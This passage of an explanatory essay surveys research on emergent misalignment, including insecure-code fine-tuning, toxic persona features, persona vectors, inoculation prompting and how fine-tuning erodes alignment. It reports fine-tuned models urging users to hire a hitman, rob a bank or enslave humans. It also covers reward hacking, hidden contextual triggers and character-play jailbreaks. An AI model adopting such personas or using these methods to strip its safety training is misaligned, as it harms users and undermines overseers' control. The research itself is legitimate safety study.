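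Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. To keep models closer to it, they limited how far the models' internal activity could move along the axis. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The models they tested are older and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may have different rates.

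More recent models also behave like base models when the text doesn't look like a chat. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers for a user's message. The model continued with the formatting code that would follow such a sentence in a programmer's notebook file, instead of writing a poem.

### Falling back to pretraining

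Further training can also undo the selection. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this *elasticity*. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, since good predictions allow shorter descriptions of a text. Let D₁ be a large pretraining dataset and D₂ a small alignment dataset. If a developer adds a little unrelated data, their theorem says that

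rate of damage to D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of damage to D₁

up to a constant factor, where damage means worse compression. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

In the experiments, further fine-tuning quickly worsened the behavior that alignment had taught. The decline slowed once a model was back near its pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, which is worrying if it holds at today's scale.

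The result is probably exaggerated, because the theorem treats the model as if it had compressed all the data together, so the order of training doesn't matter. If that were right, LIMA's 750,000 tokens could hardly have changed LLaMa. But the experiments agree with the finding that safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

### Where post-training does narrow a model

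Some effects of post-training extend beyond the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, with nothing to mark it as a conversation. A base model would be expected to continue the instructions, but Claude changed the subject every time.

Another experiment used a user's message that offered Claude one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to predict the *user's* next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it favored whichever result led to the task it usually preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

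The outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on what an assistant would like to do, so this isn't an accurate prediction of anything in the training data. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Supporters of the shoggoth view could say that the network itself acquired the preference. All these explanations imply that post-training changed more than one character.

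Post-training also tends to reduce variety. In reinforcement learning like OpenAI's, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

P_new(a) = P(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Σ_b P(b) × e^(r(b)/β)

Suppose a model gives two replies equal probability, and 70% of raters prefer the first. OpenAI's method sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds, here about 0.85. With β at 1, the model gives the first reply 70% of the time. With β at 0.2 it does so 98.6% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 99.98%. At these lower values, the model almost never gives the reply that the other 30% of raters preferred, even though the developer vetted them as carefully as the majority.

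InstructGPT provides little direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that, on a test of stereotypes, the model seemed more certain of its outputs when told to be respectful, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped. A clearer example is the OpenAI model whose answers implied more than 99% approval of President Biden.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. It can make a reply extremely rare, but it never reduces a nonzero probability to zero. A loss of variety is therefore mostly a change in default behavior, and a strong enough prompt may still bring the rare replies back.

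### Behavior that belongs to no character

All this assumes that post-training stays fairly close to the base model. Marks and colleagues warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could create goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from any character. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by playing themselves pursued winning very effectively without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could.

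*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, is more pessimistic. It argues that a developer can't select a kind superintelligence for a model to imitate, because no text by a real one exists. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of this view wrote that training might strengthen new mechanisms at the expense of those that simulate people. If a model's reasoning varies in quality and training rewards the best of it, the rewarded reasoning is the part that least resembles human writing.

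Another commenter replied that the new mechanisms would mostly be skills, such as intuition about a type of math problem, which the model would apply to whatever goal the user sets. The character would remain, and developers could keep correcting it by alternating training for skill with training for character. This seems reasonable for many skills, but the commenter made an exception for reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. The exception is important because a habit of cheating is a disposition as well as a skill, and a model can learn it even if no vetted demonstrator has shown it.

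### What vetting changes

Vetted demonstrators clearly change a model's default behavior. How much they change its range depends on the strength of the evidence against each unwanted character. In the example, the con artist had a weight of 0.5% after one refusal. A prompt that is 10,000 times likelier to come from the con artist than from the others would raise this to 98%. After five refusals, the same prompt would raise it only to 0.5%. To reach 98% again, a user would need a prompt 10,000 times stronger, which at the earlier factor of ten per sentence means eight incriminating sentences instead of four.

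Such protection can be very useful in practice, and Claude's response to the anthrax document suggests that intensive training on a narrow subject can protect even better. But it covers only the subjects that developers thought to include, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that further fine-tuning can remove much of it. The vetted group replaces the crowd only in situations similar to those it demonstrated. Forty contractors determined how InstructGPT answered an ordinary customer, but when someone asked for abusive text, it drew on the writing of people OpenAI had never interviewed.

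## The insecure-code experiments

InstructGPT wrote abusive text when prompted to. A little further training can make an assistant malicious even toward people who don't ask for anything malicious, and this can happen when every training example is computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this *emergent misalignment* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported it in February 2025, and many other researchers have since tried to reproduce or explain it.

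### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for help with ordinary programming, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. In one example, the code copies a file as requested, then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it.

On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to relieve boredom. The original GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. About 20% of the remaining answers were misaligned, compared with none from the model before fine-tuning. Some said AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazis. Another suggested that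 a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman.

The 20% figure depends on the questions and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models gave almost none.

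### When the user had a good reason

Betley and colleagues trained and compared three kinds of model. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they didn't become broadly misaligned either. The insecure-code models typically refused openly harmful requests but volunteered harmful advice to people who had asked for something innocent.

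The third comparison is the most informative. The researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared from the model's answers to the standard questions. Since the assistant's replies in the training data were identical, the difference must come from what they implied about their writer.

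The mixture formula gives a simple version of this explanation. Suppose the odds are a million to one that the assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one, and that when a user asks for ordinary code, the careful programmer leaves a serious hole 5% of the time and the malicious one 50%. Each insecure answer then shifts the odds tenfold toward the malicious programmer, so the odds are even after six such answers, and the malicious programmer's weight reaches 99% after eight. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, both programmers supply it equally often, so the odds stay at a million to one however many examples there are.

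Real fine-tuning is slower and less complete than in this calculation. After 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an incompetent programmer wrote the bad code without malice.

### Why this matters for the ceiling

None of the 6,000 replies mentions Nazis or hitmen, so the model must have learned about them earlier. Fine-tuning only made it more likely to talk like someone who admires Nazis and recommends hitmen. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, and it behaved perfectly on the eight questions by default. But it could still play a malicious character, and narrow training on another subject was enough to bring that character out.

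Post-training isn't necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained version did. They advise caution about the exact rates because the fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, which sometimes made it hard to tell a malicious answer from another piece of insecure code.

### The toxic persona feature

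Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They work at OpenAI and so had access to the model's internal activity. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced broad misalignment, and that subtle errors produced slightly more of it than absurd ones. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

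Reinforcement learning had the same effect when it rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training activated something already in the model. The written reasoning of one model trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona".

To find out what had changed, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many *features*, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in that activity, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused misalignment.

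The most powerful feature was named *toxic persona*. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded strongly to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving the model a character to play. Several other influential features tracked sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also increased more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one. But the feature doesn't account for everything these models did. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no model's pattern of bad behavior matched the pattern that any single feature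 produced.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes personas as types of people that a model learns from its training content, which is close to the persona selection model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find that content. They identified similar features in four downloadable models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The search repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The human setting the ceiling here may therefore be a fictional character.

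### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions by a simpler method, which Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, summarize. They ran a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, and recorded its internal activity h each time. The difference between the averages is a *persona vector*:

v = average of h when evil − average of h when kind

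Adding a multiple of v to the activity makes the model more evil, and subtracting it makes the model less evil. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors. They could change how much emergent misalignment appeared by intervening on the vectors during or after training.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure exists before training on bad data. Nadaf ran the same replies through an ordinary 14-billion-parameter assistant twice, presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and used the difference to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original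 model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model, although it comes from only one model. It is weaker evidence for a precise fix, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Nadaf also can't tell whether the structure came from pretraining or post-training, because the model it was extracted from had been through both.

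### Inoculation prompting

If the implied author matters, changing what an example implies about its author should change what the model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting a one-sentence request for the unwanted trait before each training example, then testing the trained model without it.

In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" came before each example, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. The insecure-code experiment used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" instead. The model still learned to write insecure code, but emergent misalignment almost disappeared. With GPT-4.1-mini, its rate fell from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein.

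The sentence's content matters, since a similar sentence that said only that the model writes code for users had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think the right sentence makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less to change. In the earlier example, the careful programmer writes an insecure answer 5% of the time, for a loss of 4.3 bits. If the added sentence raises that to 50%, the loss is only 1 bit, and the model can reduce it further without becoming malicious in general.

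But the model may still learn the malicious character and show it only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated this way gave misaligned answers when their instructions began "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions had no such effect on the original model.

They also reexamined the control in which users had a legitimate reason to request insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions resembled the training data and included a remark about preparing materials for a class. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o and stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. The legitimate reason therefore prevented most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it left some that rarely appeared on the standard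 questions.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format, and when a question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. Seven of these gave the name at most 1% of the time without the prompt, but the successfully inoculated models gave it almost every time with the prompt.

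### Explanations that need no persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the bad training data in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that data tended to get more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

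The format of the data also mattered. In one study, rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had seen something similar with a dataset of number sequences from an AI instructed to be evil. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples.

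These results count against the idea that the whole model turns into a villain. They fit the mixture formula better, because a context that resembles the bad examples should favor whoever seems to have written them. Li and colleagues also found that removing the misalignment direction they had identified with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice *more* misaligned, which is harder to reconcile with a single villain.

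Others explain the breadth by how networks store information. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes one proposal, in which features overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes another, in which being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad only at code and fits the training data better. That could be true whether or not the general solution resembles a character.

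A more basic objection is that fine-tuning on odd data can make a model forget part of its earlier training, including how to behave, and this damage may explain some of the effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless statements of unpopular taste in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. They also scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cutoffs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

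Rates of a few percent in small models are therefore weak evidence of a malicious persona. The crucial difference between the two kinds of insecure-code data didn't show up in the answers of Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model. Its rate was 1.8% to 5.2% when users had given no reason and 4.5% to 8.0% when they had given a good one. Damage is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o, because its rate rose to 20% after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code.

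### Do newer models still show it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 downloadable models with up to 671 billion parameters. To separate emergent misalignment from ordinary damage, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a version trained on secure code. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

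Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can show a strong effect after training on other kinds of bad data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from zero to 40.7%.

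The kind of data also affects how a model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues' insecure-code models were more likely to mention wanting control or violating privacy, while models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that measures eight misaligned behaviors and pairs each kind of bad data with a harmless equivalent.

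The effect also persists in some newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B, which Li and colleagues tested in 2026. But these studies didn't fine-tune the leading commercial models of late 2026, so they can't show whether years of additional safety work have made those models more resistant.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would, because in the model whose training they followed closely, misalignment began to grow while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein were more optimistic. On average, their models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

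### How much bad data it takes, and the way back

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong (1,500 answers), but for code it appeared only at 75% (4,500 answers). The two-programmer example predicts a threshold of this kind. If the careful programmer writes secure code 95% of the time and the malicious one 50%, each secure answer roughly halves the odds of malice, so those odds rise overall only when more than about 22% of the answers are insecure.

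Much smaller amounts of bad data still affect the model. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed the misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in model behavior when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats in the training data. They asked the usual questions, either plainly or with instructions to write the answer inside Python code.

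| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| All insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

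A character who is malicious about code and pleasant otherwise fits a mixture of insecure code and good chats better than a consistent villain or professional does. The good chats seem to have taught the models when to be good without removing the malicious character. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment in the code format, so screening out most of the bad examples may not be enough.

Fine-tuning a misaligned model takes surprisingly little data if the goal is only to restore its default behavior. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on about 120 secure ones. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of training steps on good health advice brought it to 0.5%, so the good examples didn't have to be about code. Recovery probably took so much less data because earlier training had already favored the helpful character.

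Some fast recoveries may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples appeared to realign its models, mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

None of these studies showed that good examples remove a model's ability to play the malicious character. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still gave a misaligned answer to about one in 240 questions in the code format, whereas the original model gave none.
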